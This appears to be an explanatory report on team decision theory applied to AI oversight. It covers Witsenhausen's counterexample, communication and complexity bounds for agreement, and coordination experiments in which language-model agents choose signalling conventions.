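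Another way to protect deferral is to change what the AI is rewarded for. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the AI's incentive to permit oversight comes from learned rewards rather than built-in doubt about what the human wants. If the AI's rewards include a bonus for asking and the overseer's don't, their goals are no longer identical. The overseer might accept that small difference to guard against a larger one.

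Garber and colleagues leave the trade-off to designers, who know where a system will be used. For disclosure, Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an AI has interfered with what they see and letting them override the interference. In the CUDA example, the AI could say that it has hidden some incompatible versions and offer a button to show them, which would keep nearly all the benefit of the shorter list.

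## What changes when one partner's action is the other's evidence?

In the delivery example, the AI's actions could not change what the overseer knew when she scheduled the staff. In the File Deletion Game, she saw whether the AI asked, so its action was part of her evidence. When one agent's action changes what the other sees, a problem with a quadratic payoff and normal noise may no longer have linear optimal rules. In the most famous example, nobody knows exactly what the best rules are.

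### Static and dynamic teams

Radner's theorem covers only static teams, whose members can't affect what the others observe. In a *dynamic* team, at least one member's action affects what another observes. Ho and Chu point out that the members of a static team can observe and act at different times.

Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, sort dynamic teams by what later members know. In a *classical* team, each member knows everything that earlier members knew, as one person with a perfect memory would. A *partially nested* team requires this only when an earlier member's action affects what a later member observes, so if the AI's action changes what the overseer sees, she must know everything the AI knew when it acted. Any other information structure is *nonclassical*. The File Deletion Game is nonclassical because the overseer sees the request but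 not the code that prompted it. The paperclip game is also nonclassical because the robot sees what the human makes but not $\theta$.

### When the later member knows what the earlier one knew

Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that the optimal rules in partially nested teams are still linear, and are unique, if the payoff is quadratic and strictly concave, the unknowns are jointly normal, and the observations depend linearly on the unknowns and on earlier actions.

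A variant of the delivery example shows why. Suppose the overseer's screen shows only the gap between the staff's best time and the delivery time, $\theta_H - x$. The AI's choice of $x$ now changes what she sees. But if she also knows the traffic and the AI's rule, she can work out $x$, add it back and recover $\theta_H$. She then has the same information as in the earlier example with a one-way channel, and the same linear rules are best. Ho and Chu's proof removes the effect of earlier actions from each member's observations in turn. The result is a static team, so Radner's theorem applies.

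The overseer can work out $x$ from the AI's inputs alone only if the AI follows a fixed rule. Ho and Chu note that when team members choose at random, knowing what they knew isn't enough to deduce what they did. An overseer with all of a randomising AI's inputs would also need the AI's random draws or an exact view of its action.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with two controllers in which the second does not know what the first knew:

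1. A number $X_0$, the state, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. The first controller sees $X_0$ exactly and adds $U_1$ to it, which makes the state $X_1 = X_0 + U_1$ and costs $k^2U_1^2$.
3. The second controller sees $Y = X_1 + N$, where $N$ is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and subtracts $U_2$ at no cost.
4. Whatever remains costs its square, $(X_1 - U_2)^2$.

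Both controllers want to minimise the expected total,

$$E\big[k^2U_1^2 + (X_1 - U_2)^2\big].$$

If the second controller also saw $X_0$, the first could do nothing and the second could subtract $X_0$ exactly. With pooled information, the minimum cost is therefore 0, so the entire cost of the best pair of rules is information loss.

Researchers usually test their methods at $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. The penalty is then 0.04 for changing the state by one unit and 1 for an error of one unit at the end. The figures below for this benchmark were calculated for this report unless a source is named.

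### The best linear rules

Under a linear rule, the first controller multiplies the state by some number $\alpha$. The second controller's best reply is then also linear, and the expected cost is

$$k^2\sigma^2(1-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}.$$

At the benchmark, leaving the state alone ($\alpha = 1$) gives a cost of 0.962, because the second controller can't remove the noise from its reading. Cancelling the state completely ($\alpha = 0$) gives a cost of 1, all from the first controller's effort. The lowest cost with linear rules is 0.96, which the first controller can reach by either leaving the state nearly alone ($\alpha \approx 0.958$) or nearly cancelling it ($\alpha \approx 0.042$).

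Halfway between them, at $\alpha = 0.5$, the cost is 1.11. The team's payoff is therefore not concave in the controllers' rules, even though it is concave in their two actions. This is because changing the first controller's rule also changes the second controller's evidence. Witsenhausen later showed how to convert many dynamic teams into equivalent static ones, as Gupta and colleagues explain. Radner's theorem still doesn't apply here after the conversion, because the conversion moves the effect on the evidence into the payoff, and the new payoff is not concave.

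Each of the two linear pairs is a person-by-person optimum, meaning that neither controller can lower the expected cost by changing only its own rule. Each controller's best reply to a linear rule is also linear. The two pairs are incompatible conventions. If the first controller leaves the state nearly alone and the second assumes that the first has nearly cancelled it, the expected cost is 21.1. With the opposite mismatch, the expected cost is 1.84.

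### Rounding the state

Witsenhausen showed that a nonlinear rule does better. The first controller moves the state to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The two levels are so far apart that the second controller would confuse them less than once in three million times. Almost all the cost comes from the first controller's effort. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) puts the total cost at 0.404, less than half that of the best linear rules.

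More levels reduce the first controller's effort, because the nearest level is usually closer. Suppose the levels are the multiples of 7, the state starts at 6.2 and the noise is +0.8. The first controller moves the state to 7, which costs 0.026. The second sees 7.8, concludes that the state is 7 and subtracts 7, leaving no error. Under the linear rule with $\alpha = 0.958$, the first controller would move the state to 5.94. The second would see 6.74 and subtract 6.46, for a total cost of 0.27.

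The first controller moves 6.2 to 7, which is further from zero, only because the second controller can recognise a 7 through the noise. The trade-off between acting and signalling is that wider gaps between levels make the state easier to read but take more effort. The table gives the expected costs when the second controller always picks the nearest level.

| Gap between levels | Effort | Misreading | Total |
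|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.310 | 0.394 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.217 |
| 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
| 8 | 0.213 | 0.004 | 0.217 |

Suppose the second controller instead observed the *original* state plus noise, $X_0 + N$, so the first controller could not change the evidence. The team would then be static, and by Radner's theorem linear rules would be optimal. The first controller would roughly halve the state, and the cost would be 0.49. When the first controller's action does change the evidence, the pair can do much better than this if the first controller signals, but they do much worse if they stick to linear rules, because shrinking the state also shrinks the signal.

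### The lowest known cost

Two refinements improve on rounding. When the reading falls midway between two levels, the second controller can choose a value between them, which halves its expected squared error. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) reports a cost of about 0.171 with this change. The first controller can also move the state most of the way to a level rather than all the way, so the steps in the graph of its rule slope slightly. Lee, Lau and Ho reached a cost of 0.1673 in 2001 with rules of this kind.

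The lowest cost in the sources used here is 0.16692291, reported by Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014) in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. Their search began with heavily randomised rules and gradually removed the randomness, which helped it avoid poor local optima. The resulting rule has five sloped steps on each side of zero, but the fifth lowered the cost by less than one part in 500,000. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) splits a nearly identical cost into 0.1285 for the first controller's effort and 0.0384 for the second's remaining error. More than three quarters of the cost therefore comes from the first controller's effort to make the state readable.

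Lu and Li's 2026 search, meant mainly to test their theory, reached 0.1736 and did not beat this record. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) instead derives integral equations for the two controllers' person-by-person optimal rules and proves a theorem on the existence and uniqueness of solutions to those equations.

No one has proved that 0.1669 is close to the optimum. Grover and colleagues derive two lower bounds, a simpler one that gives about 0.028 at the benchmark and a sharper one that gives at least 0.033. The information loss is therefore between 0.033 and 0.167. A pair that uses the best linear rules also has a convention loss of at least 0.79.

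| What the second controller sees | Rules | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the first sees | Best (pooled optimum) | 0 |
| The state after the first acts, with noise | Best known | 0.167 |
| The state after the first acts, with noise | Two levels | 0.404 |
| The state before the first acts, with noise | Best | 0.490 |
| The state after the first acts, with noise | Best linear | 0.960 |

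In the main theoretical advance of 2026, Lu and Li proved exactly when nonlinear signalling of this kind outperforms linear rules. They used AI tools to expand their arguments into detailed derivations. If $\sigma$ is at most one half, linear rules are always optimal. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only when $k$ is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2. At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, nearly ten times the benchmark value of $k$. The first controller should therefore keep using nonlinear signalling until the penalty for moving the state is almost four times the penalty for an error of the same size.

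Just below the threshold, the gain may be too small to matter. Lu and Li searched for better rules at 106 combinations of $k$ and $\sigma$ below it and found improvements at only 39. They suggest that such searches can miss gains that occur only when the state is extremely large or small.

They also proved that below the threshold, under the first controller's best rule, the ratio of the new state to the starting state keeps fluctuating as the starting state grows. No rule made of finitely many straight pieces can do this, so none of the record-setting rules with finitely many sloped steps is exactly optimal, though they may fall short by very little.

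### How far linear rules can fall behind

At the benchmark, the loss under the best linear rules is nearly six times the loss under the best known rules. Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai showed, as Lu and Li describe the result, that rounding can beat the best linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor for suitable choices of $k$ and $\sigma$.

The case $k\sigma = 1$, which includes the benchmark, shows why. For $k$ up to one half, the best linear cost is exactly $1 - k^2$, so it approaches 1 as $k$ falls. The cost of rounding approaches 0, because the effort depends on the gap between levels, not on how widely the state varies. The gap needs to widen only slowly as $k$ falls, since large noise is rare.

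Grover and colleagues give an example with $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 500$. The best linear rules cost nearly 1, while rounding to levels about 9.9 apart costs 0.00089, over a thousand times less. Their lower bound is 0.00032, so no rule can cost less than a third as much as rounding. More generally, they calculate that the best of rounding and two simple linear rules always costs less than eight times their lower bound. A pair can therefore avoid the worst losses without knowing the optimal rule.

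### An AI that acts before review

Witsenhausen's problem comes from control engineering, and applying it to AI oversight is an interpretation. In this interpretation, the AI is the first controller and a reviewer is the second. The original state is the work as the AI would do it if nobody had to check it, and the first controller's effort is the value lost by doing it differently. The reviewer sees the finished work imperfectly and has to judge what the AI did.

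For example, a coding agent might choose between a program that fits a task perfectly and a standard design that fits it slightly less well. The reviewer is less likely to misjudge the standard design if she can recognise it easily. Having only a few standard designs, which correspond to the levels, makes the work easy to read, but the AI must compromise more on the task. An AI with exactly the reviewer's goal would accept some of these compromises, and someone who looked only at the task might mistake them for carelessness or a different goal.

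The compromises help only if the reviewer knows the convention. At the benchmark, if the AI rounds to multiples of 7 but the reviewer takes her noisy reading at face value, the loss is 1.16, compared with 1 if the AI had left the work alone. If instead the AI leaves the work alone and the reviewer assumes it rounds, the loss is 5.08.

If the reviewer knew everything the AI knew when it acted, the information structure would be partially nested, and at least in this problem the AI would have no reason to compromise. Showing her only the finished work doesn't achieve this, and adding an imperfect report may not either. Grover and colleagues cite a result by Nuno Martins on a version of the problem with a separate, noisy channel between the controllers. Even when that channel is quite reliable, nonlinear rules that signal through the state instead can beat linear rules that use the channel.

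Longer chains, in which one AI agent passes work to another before a person reviews it, add a difficulty. In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) study a row of controllers who each see only a noisy version of the previous one's output. Each controller in the middle has to interpret its predecessor's signal and send a new one with the same action. Even when all but the last controller were restricted to linear rules, one three-controller example had three local optima. The best of the three changed abruptly at two values of the initial variance, so a small change in the kind of incoming work could make a different convention best for the whole chain.

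The analogy is weakest in its treatment of effort. Witsenhausen's problem penalizes every change the first controller makes for readability. In real work, a clearer program may also be a better one, in which case the AI gives nothing up by making its work readable.

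## How much communication and computation would remove the loss?

In Witsenhausen's problem, the whole loss would disappear if the first controller could tell the second the starting state. Something similar holds for any single joint decision. If an AI and its overseer share a goal and a prior, agree on a language, and can exchange enough messages without penalty before they act, they lose nothing by starting with different information.

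### A benchmark with no information loss

The AI has observed $y_A$ and the overseer has observed $y_H$. Before acting, they take three steps:

1. The AI reports $y_A$ in full.
2. The overseer works out which pair of actions has the highest expected payoff given both observations.
3. She tells the AI which action to take, and both act.

Whatever they have observed, they take the actions that the pooled plan prescribes. Their expected payoff is therefore $V_P$, which no pair of rules can exceed, so the information loss is zero. The same proof works with the roles swapped.

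The third step matters when the AI controls an action of its own. In the delivery example, the AI's traffic report removed only half of the information loss, because the AI still didn't know the rota when it chose the delivery time. In an off-switch game, the overseer's approval or refusal already serves as the instruction.

The channel can be small. Reporting one of a million possible observations takes 20 bits, and reporting one of a thousand possible actions takes 10. But the messages must arrive before anyone acts, and the agents must repeat the exchange whenever new observations come in. Because the agents share a goal, neither has a reason to misreport.

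Agreeing on what messages mean matters more when the messages carry more information. In the File Deletion Game, one extra bit that says whether the code is legacy or modern raises the team optimum from 7/4 to 2. But if the overseer reverses the two labels, she approves exactly the code that fails, and the expected payoff is −3/2, which is worse than either mismatch in the game without labels. If the agents could otherwise rely on the modern convention, adding the labels is worthwhile only if the chance of a reversed reading is below one in fourteen.

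### What a few bits can do

Often a short message removes most of the loss. Suppose the AI and the overseer in the delivery example, with $k = \sigma^2 = 1$, send each other a rough report before acting. With one bit, each can say only whether its best time is earlier or later than usual, while two bits let it pick one of four ranges. If they choose the ranges optimally, the first-order conditions give the following results.

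| Bits sent each way | Remaining information loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0 |

The first bit from the AI lowers the expected loss by 0.106, the second by 0.041 and the third by 0.014. If each bit took 0.05 off the shared payoff, the AI should send only one, because a second would take away more than it added. The pair would then knowingly accept some information loss.

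Finding the best short message can be hard, though. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents who see different things and exchange bits before someone acts on the messages. Everyone receives the same reward. An agent that can send only one bit must still decide which observations to report as 0 and which as 1. With 100 possible observations, there are about $10^{30}$ ways to do that.

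Their algorithm avoids this search by sorting each agent's observations into coarse groups. This grouping barely changes the average reward from each action over any set of the two agents' observations that a one-bit message could single out. Each agent then reports only which group its observation belongs to. If some protocol reaches a given payoff with $c$ bits, the algorithm finds one that uses about $2^{O(c)}/\epsilon^2$ bits and comes within $\epsilon$ of that payoff, however many observations are possible.

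Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect protocol with fewer than $2^{c-2}$ bits, where $c$ is the number of bits in the shortest perfect protocol. If the shortest uses 10 bits, this bound is 256 bits. An agent that can send its whole observation doesn't face this problem, because it doesn't need to find a short code.

### Why two separated agents are harder to plan for

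A single decision-maker can plan for one possible observation at a time. For each one, she picks the best available action, and that choice doesn't affect her choice for any other observation.

Two separated agents can't work out the best action for each observation on its own. The AI's best action after one observation depends on what the overseer will do after each observation she might have made. Her best action in each case depends on what the AI would do after its other possible observations. The agents may therefore have to solve for all their choices together.

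A map puzzle shows how hard that can be. The AI and the overseer are each shown a country and must name one of three colours. They must name the same colour if they see the same country, and different colours if their countries share a border. Someone who saw both countries could answer at once. Without communication, the two can be sure of success only if they have memorised the same way of colouring the whole map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Deciding whether a map can be coloured this way is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the map's size.

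Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1982) showed in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* that deciding whether two distant agents can always reach compatible decisions without communicating is NP-complete, even if one agent has two actions and the other has three. The problem becomes easy when each agent has two actions. But Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that finding the pair of rules with the lowest expected cost is NP-hard even with two actions each and a cost that is always 0 or 1.

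They trace the difficulty to person-by-person optima. Finding one is relatively easy, but no simple test shows whether it is also the team optimum. Radner's theorem provides such a test when the payoff is concave, so the delivery example took only a few lines of algebra.

Independence between observations can also reduce the computation needed. Suppose two monitors each see one of 100 possible readings and decide whether to raise a flag, and a system shuts down only if both do. If their readings are independent once the true state is fixed, each monitor's best rule is a threshold on how strongly its reading indicates danger. That leaves 101 candidate rules each, or 10,201 pairs. Without this independence, the best rules need not be thresholds, and an exhaustive search would cover $2^{200}$ pairs, about $10^{60}$. Tsitsiklis and Athans show that this version is NP-complete even when anyone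 who saw both readings would never make a mistake.

In *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Lall describes ways to summarize each member's observations, discarding detail without lowering the team optimum. These summaries can shrink the search for that optimum.

Planning is even harder when the agents act repeatedly. If an agent makes one of two observations before each of ten actions, its rule must cover 2,046 histories. If it chooses between two actions each time, the number of possible rules has 616 digits. Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that such problems are NEXP-hard even for two agents with a fixed number of steps. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying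 on an unproved conjecture. Emmons and colleagues point out that the 2002 result applies to assistance games in which both the human and the AI have private observations.

These are all worst-case results, and particular problems may be much easier. When a problem is as hard as the worst case, the team optimum is unchanged but the agents can't find it, so their loss counts as convention loss. Communication can make up for some of this. Tsitsiklis and Athans note that messages may save a great deal of computation even when they don't improve the best possible decision. An AI that reports more than the overseer strictly needs may spare both of them a search for rules that work without the report.

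### Learning good rules through practice

Agents who can't compute the best rules may be able to learn good ones. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. Only the human has private information, and the assistant has to infer her current preference from her action. The human and assistant play $T$ rounds and share a reward between 0 and 1 in each.

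The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules that anyone could pick after seeing all the preferences. The algorithms guarantee at least $1 - 1/e$ of that pair's total reward, or about 63 per cent, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

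The 63 per cent comes from a problem with a limited number of signals. Suppose a worker has $k$ buttons, each of which can call for one of many tool kits. Each kit suits some jobs, and the pair wants the buttons to cover as many jobs as possible. A simple method is to choose the kit that suits the most jobs, then the one that adds the most new jobs, and so on. Each choice closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After $k$ choices the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the best coverage, which is below $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, so the method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best coverage. The published algorithms use a more general method but guarantee the same fraction. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

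In the worst case, convention loss could remain above a third of the achievable reward, however long the pair practises. Typical losses may be far smaller, since the bound covers the worst possible set of kits.

The guarantee also holds only if the human runs her half of the algorithm, which is demanding because she must work out good rules for both agents from her past preferences. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins. If later preferences can depend on what the pair has done, an opponent who chooses them can defeat any learning method in some games. For example, with three possible preferences and two signals, the best fixed pair of rules would succeed at least two thirds of the time, but the opponent can limit the learners to half. The guarantee therefore wouldn't cover a user whose wishes change in response to the assistant's behaviour, even if she isn't trying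 to make the learning fail.

### Reaching agreement

Two agents could tell each other their estimates until they agree, instead of designing a code. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational agents have a common prior, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal. This holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has, because an estimate is itself evidence.

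Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long the conversation would take. Suppose the agents take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. He proved that they will be within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To agree within a quarter three times out of four, they need at most 64. The limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

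The proof relies on the fact that a speaker should expect a rational listener's next estimate to equal the speaker's own, on average. If the overseer puts a risk at 5 per cent and the AI replies that it is 90 per cent, the AI should expect her next estimate to average 90 per cent. She now knows the AI's estimate and has her own evidence, but on average the AI expects that evidence to move her neither up nor down. The average square of her new estimate therefore equals the average square of the AI's estimate plus the average squared difference between the two. While the agents are still more than $\varepsilon$ apart with probability at least $\delta$, each message raises this average square by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The average square can never exceed 1, so the disagreement must end within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

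Announcing an estimate exactly could take many bits, but Aaronson shows that announcing "high", "medium" or "low" is enough, though with a larger constant. He concludes that the length of the conversation is not a major barrier to agreement. Computation is a bigger barrier, because his method for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which he calls impractical.

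However, agents can agree and still make a poor decision. In Garber and colleagues' game, each agent sees one number, and acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. Each agent thinks there is an even chance that they differ, so both value acting at 1/2. They agree before either speaks, and repeating their estimates teaches them nothing. They act every time and average 1/2. If one agent told the other its number, they could act only when the numbers differ and average 1.

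*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents a condition, due to Frongillo and colleagues, under which agents who nearly agree are also nearly right. The agents' observations must be substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. In the number game, the observations are complements instead, since neither number is useful without the other.

Bedaywi and colleagues show that in some games where $c$ bits would be enough for perfect decisions, the agents immediately agree on an action worth at most $2^{-c/2}$, on a scale that goes up to 1. With $c = 10$, that is about 0.03. If the agents keep talking until their preferred action will never change again, they are guaranteed at least $2^{-c/2}$, but this can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. With a million possible observations, either agent could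 instead report its own in 20 bits.

### Agreeing about many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends these results to agents who have different priors and must agree on many things. There are $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives. Each objective is a function, the same for every agent, that gives each state a score from 0 to 1. The agents differ only in their beliefs about the state, and they must bring their estimates of every score within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

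For some choices of objectives and priors, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. In the other direction, perfectly rational agents can always reach agreement, with a total chance of failure of at most $\delta$, after on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, where $D$ is the largest number of states for any objective. For one AI, one overseer and one objective, this reduces to $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$, as Nayebi (2025) notes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*.

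The first term covers the search for a common prior. Until the agents agree, their messages keep splitting groups of states that one of them could not tell apart. With $D$ states, an agent can make at most $D-1$ splits before no groups are left to split, and in the worst case the conversation needs nearly all of these splits. The second term covers a conversation like Aaronson's once the agents have a common prior. It contains $M^3$ because each of the $M$ conversations must be more reliable for all of them to succeed.

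Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list for AI systems. The lower bound supports this conclusion only when the full list of values is extremely long. For two agents, a thousand objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, or around three kilobytes, before applying the unknown constant. The required communication becomes impractical if the number of objectives grows exponentially, for instance with the number of features that describe a situation. The bound also describes the worst case. If objectives are related, agreeing on one may settle many others.

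A large number of states is a more immediate worry. A situation described by 50 yes-or-no features has about $10^{15}$ states. Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows with $D$,

$$M N^2\big(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors are. It applies to methods in which the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way and no single bit changes their beliefs too sharply. When the priors are equal, $\nu$ is zero and the term with $D$ vanishes.

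Limited computing power makes the upper bounds much higher. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances, the bound for agents who must closely imitate perfect reasoners exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That bound is for one method, and a better one might need much less. However, Nayebi shows that any method of the same general type can perform poorly when events are rare. If the priors differ only slightly, by $\nu$, the agents may need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before they start talking.

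### When the agents start from different priors

The benchmark required a common prior so that the two agents would agree on which actions were best once they had pooled their observations. Başar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, analysed the case without a common prior. The agents still share a payoff function but average it with different probabilities, so their expected payoffs differ. The team problem becomes a game between players with different objectives.

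In a team with a common prior, the best result is the team optimum whether the agents choose their rules together or one announces a rule first and the other replies. With different priors, the order can change the result.

In the delivery example with $k = \sigma^2 = 1$ and no messages, suppose the AI believes that the best time for the staff is on average an hour later than usual, while the overseer believes that it is on average the usual time. Each knows what the other believes and neither changes its mind. The table gives the expected loss under each agent's beliefs.

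| Rules | Loss by the overseer's beliefs | Loss by the AI's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair by the overseer's beliefs | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| Best pair by the AI's beliefs | 1.167 | 1.333 |
| The overseer commits to a linear rule first | 1.100 | 1.460 |

If neither commits first, they end up with the pair in the second row. The AI expects the staff to come late, so it makes the delivery 20 minutes later than it otherwise would. The overseer thinks this is a mistake but can't change it, so she brings the staff in 10 minutes later to reduce the mismatch. The result is the same if the AI commits first.

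If the overseer commits first, she responds less to the rota, setting $y = 0.4\,\theta_H$ instead of $0.5\,\theta_H$. The AI then expects the staff to be less late and delays the delivery by only 12 minutes. The overseer expects a lower loss when she commits first and the AI expects a higher one, although both want to minimise exactly the same loss.

A curved rule would lower the overseer's expected loss slightly further, to 1.087. This fits Başar's finding that the best rule for the agent who commits first is generally nonlinear when payoffs are quadratic, signals are normal, and the agents have different beliefs about how variable the signals are. The result holds even though neither agent's action affects what the other sees. If neither agent commits first, the rules stay linear under Başar's conditions.

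He also found that, in his example with one number per agent, agents with small disagreements can still settle on linear rules by replying to each other in turn. Each agent needs to know only its own beliefs and the other's latest rule. With larger disagreements, this process may not settle.

### Is a difference in priors an information failure?

Aaronson discusses an argument by Cowen and Hanson that if two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as different schooling. Before that cause took effect they had the same prior, so their apparently different priors are really the same prior updated on different experiences. Two such agents could in principle remove the disagreement by sharing those experiences.

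Shared evidence can also reduce a disagreement even if no one finds out what caused it. In the delivery example, suppose each agent gives its initial belief about the staff's average best time the same weight as one day's rota. After both have seen nine days of rotas, the gap between their beliefs falls from an hour to six minutes. If neither agent commits first, the extra loss, calculated from the overseer's beliefs, is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to a hundredth of what it was.

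If two agents have shared every observation and still assign different probabilities, no further message will help. They have the same information and agree on the value of every outcome in every state, so this is a third kind of failure, which neither the information loss nor the misalignment loss measures.

In practice, a difference in beliefs could easily pass for a difference in goals. Suppose an overseer puts the chance that a plan will fail at 1 per cent and the AI puts it at 10 per cent. The AI will turn down some plans that she would approve. It will make the same choices as an AI that accepted her estimate but cared 11 times as much about failure, relative to success, as she does.

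## How do real pairs with a common payoff perform?

Pairs in experiments often lose a great deal even when the researchers give both members the same score, although in theory enough communication can remove a pair's information loss. Some pairs fail because each member learned its habits with a different partner. Others fail because the members don't tell each other what they need to know, even though they easily could.

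### Partners who trained separately

Researchers often train cooperative AI agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies develop conventions together, but their training doesn't show them how a stranger would interpret those conventions. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. Agents trained by self-play did well with each other but much worse with people. An agent that had practised with a model of human play did better with people than the self-play agents did.

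In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called *other-play*. Their simplest example has ten levers. Two players each choose a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but two agents trained separately will agree only a ninth of the time, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play trains an agent to work with partners who may have swapped the labels of interchangeable levers. The agent therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, the only one that an unfamiliar partner can tell apart from the rest.

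Hu and colleagues also used the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give few hints. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best training methods now average over 24 points out of 25 with unfamiliar partners. It also reports that experienced human players score above 20, and that the strongest language-model agents in another 2026 study scored about 15, even with extra software to help them make deductions.

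Overcooked is still a common test. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports a training method that beat existing ones across the five original kitchens, both with unfamiliar agents and with programs that imitate human players. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with real people and found that human-AI pairs generally scored lower than pairs of AIs, which it attributes to participants' differing experience with the game. Because a low score can reflect a player's lack of skill as well as mismatched conventions, the study also counted collisions per delivery, a more direct sign of poor coordination.

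### Language models with no agreed code

Hayler and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by using games that take almost no skill. In one, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which it is. The pair gains 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, which doesn't affect the payoff, or she can remove the wall between them so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the pair's payoff by 5. Alice can also end the game for a payoff of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a payoff of 0.5.

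One light is enough to tell Bob which animal it is, so the pooled optimum and the team optimum are both 10. The information loss is therefore zero, and any shortfall is convention loss. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well. If Alice expects Bob to guess, and thinks he shares her code with probability $q$, using the light is worth $20q - 10$ on average. This is more than the certain 5 from removing the wall only if $q$ is above three quarters.

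Five leading models from late 2025 each wrote programs containing a full set of rules for both roles. The researchers told the models that their rules would be paired with rules written separately, and asked them to aim for a high score in those pairings. In a second version of the test, every model also got the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions.

| Who plays Alice and Bob | Ordinary prompt | With the shared instruction |
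|---|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs written by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs written by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

With the ordinary prompt, programs written by different models did worse than if Alice had ended the game immediately. Their average convention loss was about 10.5, although the rules for a safe 5 were available to everyone.

The programs often tried to match the animals and the signals in alphabetical order, but they didn't all order the signals the same way. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so they used "on" for cat, although "off" comes first in the alphabet. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they used "off" for cat. Hayler and colleagues point out that a model reading the rules in German might reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

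Models also played the game live. In one round, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but chose "on means cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on means dog" was the natural reading.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time without being told this, but only about 5 per cent of the time when told. Otherwise it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

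The effect of more reasoning varied by model. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting and did so 74 per cent of the time at its highest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.2, the figure rose only from 6 to 11 per cent.

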